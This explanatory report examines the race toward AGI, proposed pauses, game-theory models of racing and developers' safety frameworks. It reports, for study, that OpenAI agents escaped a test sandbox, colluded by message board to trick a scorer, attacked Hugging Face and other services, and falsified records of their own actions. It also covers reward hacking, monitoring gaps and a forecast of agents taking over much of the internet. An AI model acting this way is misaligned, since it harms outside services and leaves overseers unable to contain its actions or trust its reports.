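# The race to artificial general intelligence: can any agreed plan slow it, and what would a pause require?

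## What are companies and countries racing toward, and what would a pause be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other American companies are trying to build it, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up with them. Many of the people doing this work would like it to go more slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not promise to slow down themselves. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's version of this argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the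 Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Whether a plan could relieve that pressure depends on which work would stop and under what conditions it could resume. To discuss both, we first need to define some terms.

### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing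 term".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the term measurable. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are old now, but the method still shows how far definitions of AGI can diverge. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out the specialized, economically valuable know-how that OpenAI's charter is about, so a model could meet one definition and not the other. Parties to an agreement to "stop at AGI" could argue for years over whether a model had reached it, so a workable limit has to name something narrower.

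Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest open questions in mathematics. That feat was superhuman in one field. A superintelligence would also surpass people in chip design, biology, military planning and most other fields, and nobody has shown such a system.

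Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. There are few of them, which makes an agreement easier to draft.

### How developers build a model, and what can go wrong

Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Specialized chips called GPUs do the arithmetic. OpenAI's largest training run to date, which produced Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas.

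Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, so that given "the capital of France is", it should rate "Paris" as likely to come next. Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and error, with the model adjusted to earn more of some reward (Fortune, 2026). A model might write a program and earn the reward if the program passes a set of automatic tests. A known weakness is reward hacking, where the model collects the reward without doing the job, say by altering the tests. Developers can halt one stage while the other continues, so "we paused training" could mean that either stage has stopped, or both.

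Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A coding model that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the faulty program is misaligned in that respect. Security means protecting models, their weights and the computers they run on from theft, misuse and sabotage, for example by encrypting the weights so that a rival cannot copy them. It now also has to include restricting what the models themselves can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's security measures as limits on "what AI systems can access or affect". Developers usually set such limits with a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other machines and from the internet.

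Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. OpenAI took an early step in that direction when it gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which it had not done before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the process is starting across the industry and warns that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

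### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause stops specified kinds of work until a specified condition is met. Pacing lets the work continue at a limited rate. A ban stops the work indefinitely.

Companies prefer to talk about pacing rather than a pause. Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), calls pacing the "more anodyne term". Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the preference to collective fatalism in the industry. If somebody will eventually invent the technology anyway, an indefinite stop looks impractical, but slowing down a little looks achievable. But a slower pace is harder to define than a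 stop, because it is clear when a training run is off, while "half as fast" requires agreement on how to measure progress.

The clearest example of a proposed ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The prohibition could therefore be lifted, but the statement sets no measure of consensus or support and names no body to decide when either has been reached, so in practice it is much closer to a ban than to a pause.

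A pause point is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, at which stated kinds of development stop. OpenAI now has one with a very small scope, which applies when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. An exit condition is what developers must show before the paused work resumes. Anthropic applied exit conditions to staff reassignments. After incidents of its own in 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

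Any plan to slow the race, whichever of these forms it takes, has to settle five things:

1. Whom it binds. If a pause binds one company, its rivals gain the time that it gives up.
2. What triggers it. This could be a date, an amount of training compute, a measured capability or an accident.
3. What stops. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, the use of models inside the company and the release of products are separate activities, and a halt to one leaves the others running.
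4. How others check compliance. Without some check, each party has to take its rivals' word.
5. What ends it. A plan with no exit condition turns into a ban, or collapses when patience runs out.

### The 2023 letter

On March 22, 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew 31,810 signatures.

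The letter made clear that the pause should cover all key actors, an ambitious scope, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue. It was vaguer about which systems were too powerful to train. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute replied that training compute was a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one. Altman complained at the time that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and he was right about that. The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" but included no method of verification.

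The terms for ending the pause were weaker still. The labs were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the only fixed term was the six-month limit, so the pause would end whether or not anyone had written the protocols. The institute itself expected the wider governance work to take longer.

No developer paused. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in a Future of Life Institute (2023) press release that companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" a slowdown might happen. After a year, Aguirre (2024) judged in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up. In its FAQs, the institute had guessed that the labs themselves would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve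 that pressure. But it had no way to get them all to commit at once.

Amodei gives a different reason for being unpersuaded by the idea. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because there was nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument has some merit, though it also suited Amodei, whose company was training such models. But it only covers alignment research. The letter's signatories also wanted regulators, auditors and a way of tracking large pools of computing power, none of which had to wait for better models. Three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, still said the technical and governance tools for a slowdown were missing.

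### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, step by step.) Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. The best public account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

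On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Many had received an unsolvable task by mistake, and some of these, while looking for a way to cheat, found a channel where they could leave each other messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main shared project was to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project. About 700 agents joined it, mostly to look for clues to how the scorer worked.

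This was reward hacking, a familiar fault, but it was larger and more organized than any previous publicly documented case. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own task. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries.

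Some findings are less alarming. The falsifications were small tests aimed at the scorer. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, but they took no payment and state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation mainly covered July 7 to 13. OpenAI has disclosed that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The investigation did not cover either of these, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The report is therefore strong on what the agents did but contains little on why the company failed to stop them sooner. OpenAI's own partial explanation is that it had concentrated its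 monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

### Why it changed minds

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal. He was moved by extrapolating to a group of agents with the same disposition but greater ability, which he argues could have done catastrophic damage and, within 6 to 12 months, might be able to take over much of the internet. That is one executive's forecast, but the claim that OpenAI was not a special case has firmer support. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

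Better security would probably have prevented this attack. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks inside a leaky sandbox, so a skeptic could call it mainly a security failure. But a more secure sandbox would not have changed what the agents tried to do once they found a gap, and more capable models will find more gaps. A company can rebuild a sandbox in weeks, while no developer has a dependable method for controlling what agents try to do.

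The model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Safety checks required only before a product launch would not have covered it, so a plan that restricts releases but not internal development would leave the same gap.

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched, and which a less careful rival can skip. Anthropic halted its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after three incidents of its own, and by September 1 it had resumed most of that work. Each company bound only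 itself, reacted to accidents that had already happened, and decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI later paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

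## Why do rivals race when each would rather slow down?

Bessent said that the United States cannot pause because China will not. This is a claim about incentives, that Americans do better by racing as long as China races, whatever they would prefer. Such claims can be tested with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Whether Bessent is right depends on how bad and how likely people think a disaster would be, and on whether one side's restraint makes it any less likely.

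### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950, the police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent or betray the other by talking. Both would get lighter sentences if both stayed silent than if both talked. But each gets a shorter sentence by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Promising to stay silent would not help, since each suspect gains by breaking the promise.

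Cooperation is easier in the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. Since both prefer the stag, a believable promise to hunt it is enough to get them to cooperate.

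Much of the argument about pausing AI is about which game the rivals are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a stag hunt, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back, provided the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it is a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula for a country's security is the country's own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, with no term for catastrophe. Under that formula, slowing down for safety only makes a country less secure, which creates the dilemma. The disagreement is more about how much weight rivals give to the danger than about logic.

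### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each choose to go fast or slow. If only one goes fast, it gains 10 units and the other gains nothing. If both choose the same speed, each gains 5. A disaster wipes out all gains, and each rival also loses a further amount, L. The chance of disaster is 5% if both go slow, 20% if one goes fast and 30% if both do. These numbers are invented, but the logic also applies to other numbers.

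If both go slow, each has a 95% chance of gaining 5 and a 5% chance of losing L, which is worth 4.75 − 0.05L on average. The same arithmetic gives the other outcomes:

| Outcome for one rival | Expected payoff | L = 10 | L = 30 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 4.75 − 0.05L | 4.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| It alone goes fast | 8 − 0.2L | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| It alone goes slow | −0.2L | −2 | −6 | −8 |
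| Both go fast | 3.5 − 0.3L | 0.5 | −5.5 | −8.5 |

Going fast against a slow rival adds 3.25 units of expected gain and 15 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice only if L is below about 21.7. Going fast against a fast rival adds 3.5 units and 10 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice only if L is below 35.

Below 21.7, going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both would be better off if both went slow, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Between 21.7 and 35, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, as in a stag hunt. Above 35, going slow is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a rival that understood the danger would slow down even if the other did not.

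Assurance that the other side will slow down helps most in the middle band of L values. At L = 25, a rival should slow down only if it is at least 67% confident that the other will, while at L = 30, 29% confidence is enough. Below the band, an inspector who truthfully reported that one side had slowed would only tell the other that it could safely pull ahead.

The band depends as much on how likely governments think disaster is as on how bad they think it would be. A loss of 21.7 is only about twice what a sole leader gains, and anybody who thinks disaster means human extinction would put L far higher. But for a government that thinks every risk in the example is a tenth as large, racing is dominant until L reaches about 322. So two governments could agree on how terrible extinction would be and still be playing different games. If one government believes L is 40 and another believes it is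 10, the first slows down and the second races past it. Promises would not help in that case, but evidence about the danger might.

Bessent's remark fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because in both games the best reply to a racing rival is to race. The games differ in whether the United States would also stop if China did, and the remark gives no evidence about that.

### The same bands in formal models

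*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the choice as a game in which two countries each pick a baseline or an accelerated pace. Whoever reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of racing. Accelerating is dominant when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the improved chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the prizes, outweighs the danger. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, accelerating is dominant until c reaches 3. Above 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching its rival's pace.

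The RAND model has no upper band, so in it fear alone never leads a country to slow down unilaterally. The model gives c the same value whether one country accelerates or both do, so once a rival has accelerated, joining in adds no further damage. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations. In the worked example, by contrast, a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 30%, and that increase makes slowing alone worthwhile when L is high.

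The same three bands appear in a more realistic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to flat out, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the best AI model is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may rise as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh find that when this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels joint restraint is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

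Two of their results matter for the timing of a pause. First, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that slow to its pace give up less growth. In one of their illustrations, the two cutoffs are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1 when safety moves at half of full speed, and they fall to 0.1 and 0.2 at nine-tenths of full speed. Second, existing models stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If safety has fallen far enough behind, firms lose more by waiting than they gain, and they race even in the equilibrium that is supposed to produce restraint. Firms may then break an agreement they would have kept earlier.

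These models start with evenly matched rivals or, in Fudenberg and Koh's case, allow a gap that the follower can close. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study a race in which one state is more likely to win from the start. Each state either races, with a 15% chance that its system escapes control if it wins, or pauses, which makes its system safe but slows its progress. They measure the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a joint pause is stable under their formulas once the harm exceeds 1.6 times that value. Above 8.9 times, pausing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does.

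If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause even against a racing laggard once the multiple passes about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. But the laggard will keep racing, even against a paused leader, until the multiple reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion". In this range, the leader's caution gives the laggard an opening. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports as its main result that falling behind also encouraged recklessness in an experimental game.

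Roussel and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that fear of losing control is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, but these are a poor guide to what leaders in Washington and Beijing would risk. Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition, co-wrote the paper.

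### When the cost of disaster cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that fear of catastrophe has no effect on the race, however large the catastrophe. The argument comes from investment theory, where the usual advice is to wait before committing to an uncertain, irreversible project. Tan asks when a player would rather deploy AGI first than let a rival do so.

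Suppose two players are racing to deploy an AGI system, and deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and worth V to whoever deployed it, and otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

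If π is 0.8 and I is 10, a player will deploy as soon as V exceeds 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 37.5 if D is 100, or 262.5 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the trigger and the break-even point the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger D widens this region by raising the break-even point without changing the trigger.

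Tan concludes that "warning shots" (serious accidents short of the worst) will not stop the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. They could even speed it up. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom has justified building AI partly by arguing that others would do it worse.

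The algebra is correct, but the result rests on the strong assumption that the rival is about to deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same level of safety. Under that assumption, the follower faces the same risk as the leader. Tan describes the rival's acceleration as the default, not as a choice that anyone could deter. The comparison omits the case where neither side deploys and safety research continues, which would raise π in Tan's own model.

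In the worked example, L affects the decision because slowing down reduces the risk from 30% to 20% if the rival is racing, and from 20% to 5% if it is not. If the risk were instead 30% whenever either side raced, L would cancel out when the rival is racing, as c does in the RAND model, and racing would always be the best reply to racing. But L would still matter when the rival is slowing down, and a joint slowdown would be stable for any L above 9. L would drop out of the decision entirely only if the risk were the same whatever either side did.

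So the crux is the factual question of whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk. If a rival is weeks away from deploying an equally dangerous system, restraint may hardly lower the risk. If the leader is well ahead, or if rivals mostly copy what it does, its restraint could lower the risk a good deal. Tan's model plausibly describes the last weeks of a close race, but it is a much less plausible description of the years before.

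The summer of 2026 provided a small test. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for pacing, which suggests that fear had some effect. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies did not agree on a limit. The rivals seem to have moved from the prisoner's dilemma into the middle band, where they would slow down together but not alone. Alternatively, a few weeks may not have set them back in the race, in which case Tan's prediction has not yet been properly tested.

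### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, has an awkward implication for transparency. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rivals, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

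The size of μ determines how far skill counts against risk-taking. When μ is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions, because differences in skill decide the race. When it is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 60% |
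| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity reduces the risk. For two fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts it from 42% to 23%.

Surprisingly, knowing how skilled rivals are makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is just behind it also knows that dropping a few precautions could decide the race. When everyone's skill is public, the leader takes exactly as much care as its lead allows, so a winner with a narrow lead is more dangerous than one with a wide lead.

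The teams in this model learn about each other's skill and cannot make or enforce an agreement. An inspector provides a different kind of information, namely whether a rival is keeping a promise, so the model doesn't show that inspections are dangerous. The model is also pessimistic because it assumes that no disaster can be worse than losing to the most hated rival. In the worked example, this assumption corresponds to L = 0, the bottom of the racing band. Roussel and colleagues deliberately drop it, which is the main reason they find that a pause is possible.

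### Two players, one prize?

The real race has more than two players, including several American and several Chinese companies, and a stag hunt gets harder with more players. If a developer has five rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is only 59%. That is below the 67% confidence a rival needs in the worked example at L = 25. States are also made up of companies, agencies and politicians, and Roussel and colleagues point out that elections every few years can pull a government away from its country's long-term interest. It matters whether companies or states are driving the race, because a government can stop a race among its own companies by law, but nobody can do that to a race between states.

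It is also not obvious that there is a single prize. In the RAND and Tan models, the game ends when somebody gets AGI. Yet when Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached it, the company's competitors carried on as before. If there is no finish line, rivals face each other repeatedly, which helps cooperation. But AI that rapidly improved itself might create a finish line by giving one rival a lead that the others could not close.

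The assumption that the winner takes all is the most doubtful and probably the most important. Abraham and colleagues note that a second mover can benefit from the first mover's efforts, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the best model. How quickly followers catch up is an empirical question, and the size of the American lead is part of it. The payoffs are very sensitive to the answer, as the worked example shows when the leader gets 7 and the laggard 3, in place of 10 and nothing:

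| Version of the worked example | Racing is dominant below | Slowing is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | L = 21.7 | L = 35 |
| Leader gains 7, laggard gains 3 | L = 5.7 | L = 11 |
| Going fast carries a certain charge of 2 | L = 8.3 | L = 15 |

### What would change the outcome

Sharing the gains is therefore one of the strongest ways to discourage racing. In Tan's model, with the numbers used above and D at 100, guaranteeing the follower a 40% share would remove the suicide region, and the required share approaches half as D grows. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty under which the winner must hand over part of its profits. But nobody could force a winner that dominated everybody else to pay. The clause works best when the winner would not take everything, and in that case the race is already less desperate than Tan assumes.

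Liability would make the racer pay for risks that it would otherwise share with everybody. Tan calculates that a developer would have to face a private penalty of 2D, on top of its own loss, for its incentives to match the interests of both players. It could not pay after a catastrophe, so it would post the money beforehand and forfeit it if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still help. The table's charge of 2, a fifth of a sole leader's prize, moves both thresholds by more than half. A national regulator could impose such a charge on companies, but a state that expected to dominate the world might accept the charge and keep racing.

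The timing of a penalty matters too. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, risk falls only on the company that takes it. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the rules, a company that fails its final risk draw loses everything it earned, including the prize. Two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each. Two that never play safe expect 68 each before the risk of losing everything is deducted, so both would do better playing safe if the maximum risk is above about 13%. Even so, the unsafe choice earns more in every round, because the penalty comes only at the end.

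Rivals that interact repeatedly can punish each other for speeding up. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat works if AGI is probably far off and both countries benefit more in the meantime from steady development than from racing, but it weakens as AGI approaches. In a simpler version of their game, where each country commits to one pace from the outset, the interim reward for restraint must exceed the net gain from racing multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If p falls from 90% to 50%, the required reward becomes nine times as large, so cooperation is easiest to arrange while AGI is still far off.

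Punishment also requires someone to detect the violation. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that many developers can cooperate indefinitely if they benefit from sharing knowledge, audits are affordable and punishments are credible. But the proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem that requires perfect monitoring, whereas Young assumes that audits miss a fifth of violations.

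Tan expects verification to ease the pressure early in a race, since a leader who can see that its rival is years behind has no reason to hurry. Near the end, verification could backfire, because a laggard who learns that the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a shared prize.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how slowly cheating can be detected before an agreement fails, when firms see only each other's deployed models. If the danger is great enough, restraint lasts however slow detection is, and if the danger is small, restraint fails even when detection is quick. For dangers in between, restraint lasts only if detection is fast enough to stop a firm from building a secret lead that makes cheating worthwhile. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was this kind of hidden model, and a rival watching OpenAI's products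 would not have known that it existed.

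## What has commercial competition done to companies' promises to stop?

Developers began publishing promises to stop in 2023, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Such a promise can reduce the pressure to race, because rivals no longer have to guess whether a company would slow down. But it works only if they believe the company would keep it even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic made the firmest promise, then withdrew it in February 2026, citing competition as one reason. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, for about two weeks each time, but kept selling its products.

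### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, and the framework lists the safeguards the developer must have in place for such a model. The promise to stop is the part of the framework that sets out what happens if the model arrives before the safeguards are ready.

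The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has to stop, although it has a commercial interest in continuing. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

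The framework had its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed work on the model until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The threshold worked as it should, since OpenAI acted on a doubt without waiting for proof. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement, and only OpenAI judged whether the "sufficiently minimized" standard had been met.

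### Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models whenever it could build them before it could meet the safeguards for their level. The exception for other developers' behavior covered only extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

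In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception by adding that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of those measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". TIME reported that Anthropic kept one conditional promise, to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was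 significant. A developer in second place, or one that thought it was, could therefore carry on.

Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also complained that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as protection against the best state-backed hackers, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

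The main argument depends on whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk, which also determined the result of Tan's model. The argument is strongest for a company whose absence nobody would notice. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, and rivals watched and copied it, so its restraint could have had more effect than in 2023. Anthropic could also have made the same argument in 2023, when rivals were already racing, but it made the promise anyway. It had hoped that its example would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar rules. Other companies did publish frameworks, but governments made few binding rules, and Anthropic stood to lose more and more by keeping the promise.

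### What rivals' behavior permits

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. Under its April 2025 framework, it may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

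Google DeepMind's clause is looser than OpenAI's, which requires evidence about a particular rival before the company relaxes its safeguards. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everybody adopts them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt something similar, so it could hold back by pointing to a general lack of progress.

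A reasonable case for such clauses is that, in a stag hunt, a promise to be careful as long as rivals are careful gives those rivals a reason to continue. But the clauses also let each company lower its safeguards toward those of its least careful competitor. If one rival protects a Critical model badly, OpenAI could weaken its own protections considerably and still have stronger ones than that rival. That would make it easier for a third company to relax its protections too. OpenAI must announce any change, which slows this process but also informs the third company.

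In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman (2026) is much vaguer in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds, but he names no trigger, and nothing in the passage obliges OpenAI to stop competing.

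### The price of stopping

Fortune reported from Anthropic's November securities filing that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its future spending commitments, mostly for computing, came to about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, enough to cover about 15% of the commitments. Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay for the rest.

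Growth makes even a short delay expensive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, or roughly 14% a month. If a one-month pause set all later growth back by a month, the company's revenue would be about 12% lower in every later month. At the previous quarter's growth rate of 144%, it would be about 26% lower. These figures overstate the cost of a pause in training, since the company would continue to sell existing models and could use the idle computers to serve customers. But they leave out the loss of customers to a rival's better model, which may matter more.

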